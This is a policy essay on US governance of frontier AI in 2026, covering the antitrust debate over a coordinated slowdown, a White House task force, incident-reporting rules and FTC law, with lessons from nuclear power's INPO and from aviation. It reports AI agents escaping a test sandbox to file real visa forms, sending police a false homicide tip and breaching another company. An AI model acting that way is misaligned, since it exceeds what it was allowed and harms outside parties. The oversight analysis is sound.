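The Justice Department has been more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who runs its antitrust division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering updating the 2014 cyber guidance to cover AI. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, but said none had asked for one (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption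 Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026). Woodward may not keep the job, because Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the division (Legal 500, *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*, 2026).

Other critics of an exemption come from both left and right. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, says genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

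Kanter is largely right about sharing information about flaws and adopting common tests, but his answer does not help with a pause, the one form of cooperation for which companies really would need protection from antitrust law. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports the views of unnamed antitrust specialists, who mostly preferred agency guidance to an exemption. One specialist warned that the engineers' case may prevent agencies from trading competition against safety. If so, agencies could issue guidance to reassure companies about talking to one another, but they couldn't safely approve a joint slowdown.

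Another of the Chamber's contributors would avoid the antitrust problem by having the government regulate AI in advance. Developers that obey the same rule are not conspiring, even if the rule slows them all down. Amodei also says that regulating every American frontier developer would be the most effective way to pace AI, because it would cover the companies that refuse to cooperate.

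## A standing task force, incident reports and the use of existing law

An interagency task force is a committee of officials from several departments, and a president can create one with an order, a memo or a social media post. It cannot write rules that bind companies.

If a developer's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the FBI might treat this as a crime, CISA as an attack on critical infrastructure, and the FTC as a failure to protect consumers. The developer might get three sets of questions, or none if each agency assumed that another was in charge. A task force can decide which agency leads, collect what each one knows and recommend changes to the president, but it cannot fine the developer or order it to answer questions.

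Even an agency that has such a power normally has to propose a rule, take public comments and publish a final version that courts can review. Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) noted that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free speech challenge.

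### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. It reports to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the leaders divided the work at the force's first meeting, on 15 October. Each leader has only the legal powers of his main job.

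| Leader | Main job | Work on the task force | Power over developers from the main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of National Intelligence | Carrying out the Accord, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross | Almost none |
| Emil Michael, vice chair | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Incident reporting and response | Influence over Pentagon contracts |
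| Scott Kupor, vice chair | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce | Critical infrastructure | None |
| Andrew Ferguson, vice chair | Chairman of the FTC | Law enforcement and responsibility | Investigations, orders and lawsuits |

Only Ferguson runs an agency that can take a developer to court. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

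Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, Hindustan Times reports, while David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part as outsiders. Under the *Cheney* ruling, the outsiders' participation would not require the task force to meet in public unless they had a vote or a veto.

The charter, as reported, requires the task force to report to Trump within 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the period runs from the announcement, or 12 February if it runs from 15 October, when the task force adopted the charter. According to the White House's account of the meeting, the task force itself was also established for 120 days. Unless Trump extends it, it could close just as its reporting system is ready.

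The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology will provide part of the analysis. It will study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Asianet Newsable reports that Sacks leads the study, which will draw on experts including Nobel laureates. He helped to stop the May order on testing, so people who want stronger rules have reason to look closely at how he chooses those experts. The council ordinarily meets in public, which should make this scrutiny easier.

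The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

### The visa applications and the demand to report

By then the task force had made its first demand of the companies. Anthropic had been testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

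Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day on this and several other incidents. In one of them, a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

The task force responded on 9 October with a statement to Axios, first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The statement called disclosing and fixing such incidents a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The leaders also warned companies that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. The statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

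They had good reason to worry about delay. Anthropic's model sent the false police tip on 18 July, and the company took 72 days to notice. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The article's author, who co-founded a security company, counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October. He thinks the true number is probably above 80, and that about half of the incidents affected an outside party. His company sells protection against such attacks, so his estimate deserves some caution, though the delays are easier to check.

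If Anthropic had been required to report within, say, three days of discovery, the Philadelphia police would have learned of the tip only slightly sooner. Anthropic discovered it in late September and told them in early October, so nearly all the delay came before anyone at the company knew. A reporting rule would need to come with some requirement to monitor agents, because otherwise a company that watched its agents less closely would have less to report.

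Michael's job is to design a system for developers to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". He was still working on the protocols with the companies in mid-November.

### What counts as an incident

On 16 October 2026, CISA, the NSA and NIST jointly issued guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which covers what developers should do when an agent goes wrong in training or testing. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and thereby compromises the limits or safeguards its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that caused no control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

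| Event | Classification under the guidance |
|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment and submits a real visa form | Control incident |
| Staff discover before a test that the agent could have reached the real form | Probably a near-miss |
| An outsider tricks an agent into stealing a file | Not mainly a control incident, because someone instructed the agent |

The last row matters because Michael's system is also meant to cover jailbreaks. His system would cover the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, but the agencies' definition would not, so developers need to know which definition applies to each report.

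The ten practices cover everything from preparation to reporting. Developers should give agents only the access they need, assume that agents will often find security flaws, and make sure agents cannot tamper with the software that monitors them. After an incident, staff should preserve the evidence, shut down the agent and pause similar ones. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for instance by replaying it. Developers should also take care when fixing problems during training, because a careless fix might teach the model to repeat the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

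The agencies ask developers to notify anyone whose systems were compromised, meet their existing legal duties, and then voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA. The task force had called disclosure an obligation a week earlier, but the agencies describe much of it as optional. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why.

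The biggest gap in the guidance is the lack of a common severity scale. The agencies leave that for later work and tell each company to set its own scores. One developer might log the visa applications as trivial because the State Department processed none, while another might treat them as serious because an agent reached a live government system. Officials would then learn more about how the two companies rate incidents than about their models. NIST plans further guidance and a group in which developers and others can compare experience, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

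A TechRadar article criticizes the guidance for giving no advice to the victims of these incidents. The guidance is indeed written mainly for developers, but victims would benefit considerably if developers followed the practice of notifying affected parties, since several victims learned of a breach only months later.

### What could make reporting compulsory

The statement of 9 October is not known to cite any statute and does not by itself bind a company. Under its reported charter, the task force would examine whether developers should have a legal duty to notify the government, which suggests they do not already have one. On 17 October, according to MeriTalk, Clayton gave the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

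Some existing laws impose similar reporting duties. Under a 2022 law, critical infrastructure companies will have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once CISA's rule is in force. But that duty falls on the company that is attacked, so if an AI agent broke into a bank, the bank would have to report it and the agent's developer generally would not.

According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. The state defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so the visa applications would probably not count. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

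The federal government could use two existing laws to compel reports from AI developers. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act was the basis for Biden's reporting requirement, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to file annual or special reports about their business, and companies that ignore an order face daily penalties. In September 2025 the FTC used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions.

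The FTC could send a similar order to each frontier developer and ask for a dated list of every control incident in the past year. There are fewer than ten frontier developers, so the order would not need advance approval from the White House budget office, which the Paperwork Reduction Act requires for orders to ten or more companies. Section 6(b) orders are slow, so they suit a yearly list much better than a warning in the first hours of an attack. A company might also challenge a permanent reporting duty on the grounds that the FTC should create it by rule.

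### The offer to limit liability

At a task force meeting on 12 November, officials changed their approach and urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents. The limit would last for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, and was meant to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* attributes this account to an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg. The official said the standards agencies use when they act against a company after an incident may be out of date and may discourage it from sharing information.

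Reuters gave a narrower account, based on a spokesperson's statement. The Standard's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says the task force only discussed options for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. The difference matters because protecting a bank that reports an attack helps the victim, while protecting the developer whose agent attacked the bank may leave the bank to cover its losses.

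The case for some protection is strong. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Suppose an incident carries a $10 million penalty and the company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that anyone else will discover it. Hiding it costs $3 million on average, while reporting it costs the full $10 million. The government can make reporting less expensive than hiding by cutting the penalty for reported incidents below $3 million, raising the penalty for hidden ones above about $33 million, or combining smaller changes to both. In October the task force threatened companies that hide incidents but named no penalty, and in November it moved towards leniency.

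A safe harbour that forgives the incident itself gives a developer less reason to prevent the next one. A narrower version would stop officials from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts in other ways. Aviation's confidential reporting system offers limited protection of this kind to pilots and others who report their mistakes.

As with antitrust, a promise of leniency from the FTC or the Justice Department would not stop a state attorney general, a customer or Hugging Face from going to court. Congress can offer more protection. Its 2022 law on critical infrastructure bars courts from admitting a company's required report as evidence. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information also offers some protection, but The Standard notes that it is due to expire in December.

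Companies also need to trust the people who receive their reports. Michael works for the department that has barred Anthropic from its supply chain, and Ferguson's agency is investigating several leading developers. Unless the task force states clearly which officials may see a report and what they may do with it, a company's lawyers will probably advise sending as little as possible.

### Broken promises and the FTC

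Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. The FTC does not need to prove that the company meant to deceive.

A voluntary commitment can acquire legal force through the FTC's power to sue over false claims. For example, the commission could sue if one of the Accord's signatories announced that an independent auditor checks its models but had never let the auditor in. The commission usually presumes that safety claims matter to customers. It would have much more trouble with a promise of "robust" controls, because the company could say that its controls were robust in its own judgement.

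The first penalty is often small. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and paid nothing. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement. A developer that breaks a safety promise might likewise receive only an order at first, but the order would make the promise binding. Deception law also has the drawback that a company can avoid much of the risk by promising less.

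The FTC can call a practice unfair, even if the company promised nothing, when the practice causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that harm. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the commission use this power against a hotel chain with poor data security. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to have "reasonable" security, because the order did not say what the company had to do. An order to a frontier developer would need to list specific steps, which the October guidance could supply.

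An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Shorouk News, within days of the Accord the FTC prepared for legal action over the safety of AI products.

The inquiry may encourage honest reporting more than the task force's warning does. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of obstructing an FTC investigation by concealing a data breach. A manager who hid an incident after investigators had asked about such incidents would risk the same charge, but it would be much harder to prosecute one who stayed silent when nobody had asked.

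### Computer crime and product liability

Clayton has said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." This oversimplifies criminal law. The main offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 require a person to break into a computer intentionally, or to cause damage knowingly. Prosecutors can attribute an employee's intent to the company, but a model is not legally an employee, and no court has settled whether it can have the intent these offences require.

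If nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, the company was at most careless, which is not enough for a prosecution. That would change if staff had seen the agents breaking in and let them continue. The visa applications would be even harder to prosecute, because anyone can open and submit the State Department's form.

Carelessness matters more in civil law. In an interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor pointed to existing product-liability law. But that law comes mostly from the states, and injured people enforce it by suing. It works best for physical injury or damaged property, whereas many victims of an agent lose only the money they spend on investigating and cleaning up. An article in National Law Review predicts that courts will use the October guidance as a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably.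 If they do, a developer that ignores the voluntary practices could have to pay damages as a result.

### The Justice Department's task force and the promised list of laws

The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memo dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The associate attorney general and an associate deputy attorney general lead it, and the FBI takes part. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeps offices from working against each other, recommends priorities and serves as the department's contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It also absorbs an earlier AI task force and will write guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge a company's compliance efforts.

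The memo concentrates on foreign governments, criminal organisations and companies that commit fraud. Its clear priority is therefore people misusing AI, and accidents like the visa applications fit less well. Prosecutors should notify the new group, at its request, before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle. They are not expressly required to get its approval, but National Law Review expects the extra step to slow cases down and give companies' lawyers another place to make their arguments.

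The coming guidance could make the safe harbour more concrete. The department's Criminal Division already promises not to prosecute companies that report their own crimes, cooperate fully and repair the harm, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A version for AI incidents would specify how soon a developer must report and what it must hand over to qualify.

Michael said on 4 November that the Super Intelligence Force would set out all the laws that apply to AI developers "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He hoped to give the public confidence in the companies, and warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write something that could kill the industry. The two weeks ended on 18 November, and no news report up to early December appears to describe such a list. A list would create no new duties,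 but it would still be useful to developers and agencies. An accurate one would probably show that no federal law clearly requires a developer to report its own agent's misconduct.

### Criticism from Congress

Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, Hindustan Times reports. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or amount to public relations. Both have their own bills on the subject, but the task force's 120-day term and lack of penalties support their criticisms.

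Clayton, a former chair of the SEC, expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, and has compared this with how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. He told Lara Trump that the public wants to know "the government is the cop on the beat", but that officials should not hold developers back.

His comparison has some merit. Federal Reserve examiners resolve many problems with a bank privately, long before anyone issues a formal order, and they can adapt to a new kind of risk faster than Congress can. But bankers have a strong reason to be frank with them, because Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to inspect banks and order them to stop unsafe practices. Clayton has asked for the same frankness without having that power. Kupor seems to recognise the problem, since he wants officials to be able to verify what outside auditors tell a company's board.

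The next Congress may supply some of the missing authority. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs, though not clear ones, that a requirement to report incidents to Congress could win enough votes to survive a veto. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all voted to override Trump, they would need up to 40 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

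## Nuclear power: state monopoly, licensing and inspection by the industry itself

Over the past ninety years, nuclear technology in the United States has come under most of the arrangements that people now propose for AI, including a voluntary agreement, state ownership, licensing and inspection by fellow companies. Congress created all of them except the voluntary agreement, which physicists made among themselves in 1940, and the inspection body, which electricity companies founded in 1979.

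### The physicists' agreement of 1940

In early 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, first tried to arrange an agreement to keep uranium research from German scientists. Scientists had just discovered that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons to cause further splits, the chain reaction might power a bomb. Szilard and a few colleagues proposed that laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark share their results only with one another. Researchers would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them.

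Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), gives several reasons. The team doubted that every laboratory would keep to the agreement, and feared losing credit and funding to one that didn't. They had also read a news release wrongly reporting that Americans had already published the same finding. Because of the French refusal, the Americans gave up on the agreement and released the papers they had been holding. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, which led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

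A year later Szilard asked the government's small committee on uranium to do something about secrecy. An admiral at its April 1940 meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, took this on through the National Research Council, part of the private National Academy of Sciences. The government's 1945 history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes the procedure:

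1. A journal editor who was unsure about a paper on fission sent it to Breit, directly or through the chairman of the main committee.
2. Breit usually circulated it to the five other members of his subcommittee.
3. They considered whether publication was wise, and Breit told the editor the outcome.

Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit, as Joliot's team had feared. The Smyth Report calls the arrangement "purely voluntary" and very successful. Weart says the physicists ran it without government participation. That slightly overstates their independence, because Lyman Briggs, who headed the government's uranium committee, sat on the subcommittee. But he had no power to punish anyone who published.

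The secrecy may have affected the war. The Americans withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because German troops were overrunning France by then. Nearly all important American physics papers also passed through one journal, the *Physical Review*, which gave him a convenient checkpoint. Even so, in June 1940 the journal printed a paper on the first step towards making plutonium, and protests about it helped settle the argument in favour of secrecy. AI developers release their own models, so they would have no similar checkpoint for enforcing an agreement.

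### State ownership, then licences

After the war Congress replaced informal control with a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of the country's fissionable material and of nearly all the facilities that produced it. The government allowed no competing reactor companies, so it had none to coordinate. The act also restricted information about making weapons and nuclear fuel, including anything private scientists discovered without government help.

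The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, but they needed a permit from the Atomic Energy Commission to build one and a licence to operate it. The commission could inspect reactors and suspend or revoke licences. Because private insurers would cover only part of the possible cost of a major accident, Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on AI risk, notes that the act capped companies' liability at the maximum insurance available to them. Under a 1975 amendment, the owners of all American reactors must contribute if an accident costs more than the first layer of insurance covers.

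The 1954 act told the commission to both promote and regulate nuclear power. By the early 1970s critics, including some of its own safety researchers, were accusing it of playing down doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over research and promotion. A president could not have split the commission by executive order, because a statute gave it both jobs. The Commerce Department now has a similar mix of duties in AI, since it tests models for danger and promotes American business.

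### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, a licensed plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The effects on health nearby were very minor, according to *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026). The accident was avoidable. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced the same kind of stuck valve and made a similar mistake. They recovered in time, but nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned from it.

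Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter issued an executive order creating a commission of inquiry led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Carter needed no new law, although Congress had to pass a resolution before the commission could compel witnesses to testify. The Kemeny Commission reported in October that both the NRC and the industry had concentrated on equipment and neglected the people who ran it. It urged the companies to set their own safety standards and have an independent body check their compliance. The companies had already begun to create such a body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which started work that December.

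Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, stresses that no legislation or executive order produced INPO. He thinks the companies formed it because they belatedly realised that they were insuring one another. But they had been doing so since 1975 and formed no such body until a reactor melted down, as Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. The public reaction probably mattered more. According to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, so every company suffered for a failure at one plant.

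INPO has 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member. A typical inspection lasts roughly two weeks, and inspections have traditionally taken place about every two years. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies watches operators at work, looks at maintenance and training, and compares what it sees with the industry's best practice. NRC inspectors mainly check whether the plant meets its legal requirements, which is a lower standard. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

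The team reports to the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant. In the 1980s the ratings ran from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year INPO's president reads out the ratings at a private meeting of all the chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant must face the other executives whose businesses that plant endangers. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, describes this peer pressure as central to INPO's success.

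Insurance adds financial pressure to the embarrassment. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to INPO members and takes INPO's inspections into account when it sets premiums, as Trout explains. INPO membership is voluntary in law, but the NRC requires plants to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident, so a company would find it very difficult to leave INPO and keep its reactors running. The NRC also relies on INPO to oversee much of the training of plant staff.

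INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential. This makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it leaves the public unable to judge whether INPO is tough enough.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, tested what INPO could do with a member that would not listen.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the two top executives |
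| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant its lowest rating, 5 |
| October 1986 | INPO inspects again and raises the rating to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO lowers the rating to 5 again |
| 11 January 1988 | INPO's president writes to a committee of the company's board |
| April 1989 | The NRC approves a restart |

Most of these dates come from the January 1988 letter by INPO's president, Zack Pate, which the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded to the NRC. INPO had recognised the poor management 27 months before the shutdown. Pate and the NRC's chairman repeatedly warned the chief executive in private, but the company did not fix the problem.

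INPO also missed the most serious problem. Control room staff had at times slept on duty for at least five months before the shutdown order, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The behaviour therefore went back to about the time of INPO's October inspection, after which the plant's rating went up. The NRC's inspections had not caught it either, and the agency acted only after someone reported it.

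The company then tried to blame the operators. In August 1987, INPO told a committee of the board that it believed the trouble started at head office. In December the company refused to let INPO read its internal interviews about the sleeping. It agreed after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. In the interviews, staff described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others when operators fought with rubber bands and paper balls.

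After Pate wrote to the board committee, INPO asked for the letter to be published. Austin told the NRC on 29 January that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", and resigned five days later. Trout, drawing on Rees, says INPO engineered the removal of the company's two top executives by leaking damning information to the NRC. "Leaking" seems too strong a word for this letter, at least, since Austin sent the NRC a copy himself.

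INPO diagnosed the plant's problems better than the NRC did, but its criticism carried far more weight once the NRC had closed the plant and would decide when it reopened. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the NRC's largest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Most companies could absorb a fine of that size, but not the loss of a plant for two years.

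### How much safer the plants became

American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since 1979. In 1980 they generated about 56 per cent of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year, and about 88 per cent in 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor each year to fewer than one by the late 1990s.

No American nuclear plant has had a comparable accident since Three Mile Island. The country's commercial reactors had operated for a combined total of roughly 500 years before that meltdown, and have operated for more than 4,500 since. At the old rate of one meltdown in 500 years, there would have been about nine more. A single accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but even at half that rate, the chance of seeing none would be only about one per cent, so the meltdown rate has probably fallen.

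It is harder to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no plants outside INPO for comparison. In the same years, the NRC ordered major changes to equipment and training and placed more of its own inspectors permanently at the plants. In the 1990s, new electricity markets rewarded plants that ran reliably, and owners closed or sold some of the worst. Camacho reports that a 1998 modelling study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That is useful evidence about reliability, which usually goes with safety but isn't the same thing.

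In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years while both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected the plant.

### Whether AI developers could inspect one another

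David Victor, a professor at the University of California San Diego, proposes an institute like INPO for AI in the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). He sits on INPO's advisory board, so he knows it well but may be inclined to admire it. *Catastrophic Liability* calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Sayash Kapoor and other critics reject comparisons with nuclear weapons because AI lacks their central control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events. *Catastrophic Liability* replies that civilian nuclear power is a fairer comparison. It probably is, but INPO depended on several conditions that AI only partly meets.

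An accident at one nuclear company hurts the others, and to some extent the same is true of AI developers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, warns that one disaster could bring on an "AI winter", in which the whole industry shrinks. But a shared danger doesn't by itself make a company careful. Suppose a precaution costs one developer $30 million and would save each of five developers, including itself, $20 million in expected losses. The industry would save $100 million, but the developer paying for the precaution would save only $20 million, so it will skip the precaution unless the others pressure it.

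An AI developer can also win customers when a rival has an accident, which weakens the sense of shared fate. Victor doubts that any incident so far is serious enough to bring about real self-regulation.

Competition is a larger difference. In 1979 most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, and state regulators set their prices, so a company in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to train operators. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival would see trade secrets. Victor expects few companies to lend their key employees and suggests hiring independent engineers on good salaries instead. That would protect secrets better, but the inspectors might know less about current methods.

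INPO survived when electricity companies began to compete in the 1990s, but by then its members had worked together for over a decade. The oil industry is a less encouraging example. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The following year, the oil companies, which compete with each other, set up a safety centre within their own lobby group rather than as an independent inspectorate.

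Companies that inspect their competitors may also start to protect them. Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath, who favours peer review of AI models, concedes in Live Science that it could turn into a cartel. INPO has largely avoided this danger because it does not decide how much electricity anyone sells. The nuclear companies' current fuel consortium does coordinate supply, and needed a section 708 agreement. An AI institute would be safest from antitrust claims if it inspected safety practices and took no part in setting release dates.

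Reactor inspectors also know fairly well what to look for, because engineers understand how a reactor overheats and can test the valves and pumps that prevent it. Nobody has a comparable list of what to check in frontier models, whose abilities change with each release. Victor warns that inspectors who don't know what to look for can do more harm than good.

But many of the failures at Three Mile Island and Peach Bottom concerned training, management and attention, and peers could examine the same things at an AI developer now. They could ask who watches the agents overnight, or how long staff take to respond to an alarm. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent police a false tip, and an inspector could have criticised that delay without knowing why the model sent the tip. The Accord's outside auditors might raise the same point, but only with Anthropic's own board, whereas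 INPO's president would have told every rival chief executive.

AI developers don't need a licence to operate, so an AI institute could not count on the government to order a shutdown, as it did at Peach Bottom. The Commerce Department's export controls can take a model off the market, but their legal basis is disputed and they are not tied to regular inspections. Victor suspects that the government has lost the ability to intervene credibly, whoever is president. Trout instead proposes a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through an insurer they own together, which could inspect them and raise their premiums. This would give an AI institute some of the leverage that INPO gets from its insurer, but a president could not impose the requirement on every developer without a statute.

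The nuclear industry may soon show how well INPO works with a weaker regulator. In March 2026 Nilsen reported that NRC officials were proposing to cut annual inspection hours by 40 per cent while keeping the inspectors stationed at each plant. Nieh has defended reductions by citing the industry's strong safety culture, which INPO helped to build while the NRC was inspecting more.

New reactor companies are also staying out of INPO. Camacho found that by April only one of the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully before the NRC had settled how it would oversee small reactors. These companies have a reason to join later because they will eventually need a licence and insurance to sell electricity, whereas a new AI developer can release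 a model without either.

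## Aviation: shared accident data, protected reporting and delegated certification

American aircraft makers and airlines have needed federal approval for a century, and the industry asked for it. After the First World War, pilots bought surplus military planes cheaply and sold stunts and joyrides. Their crashes put off passengers, bankers and insurers, and many states had few rules or none. Manufacturers concluded that flying would not become a serious business unless somebody kept dangerous pilots and planes out of the air. A board appointed by President Calvin Coolidge agreed, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. The act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, write traffic rules and investigate accidents. The government also built lighted airways and navigation aids, so companies got something in return for complying. OpenAI and Anthropic have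 asked for national rules too, but AI developers have found plenty of customers without them, so the industry has less reason to accept strict ones.

Under the 1926 arrangement, the Commerce Department investigated accidents that its own equipment might have caused. In 1935 an airliner crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department blamed the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the department. Congress experimented with separate investigators from 1938. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened in 1967 and became fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975.

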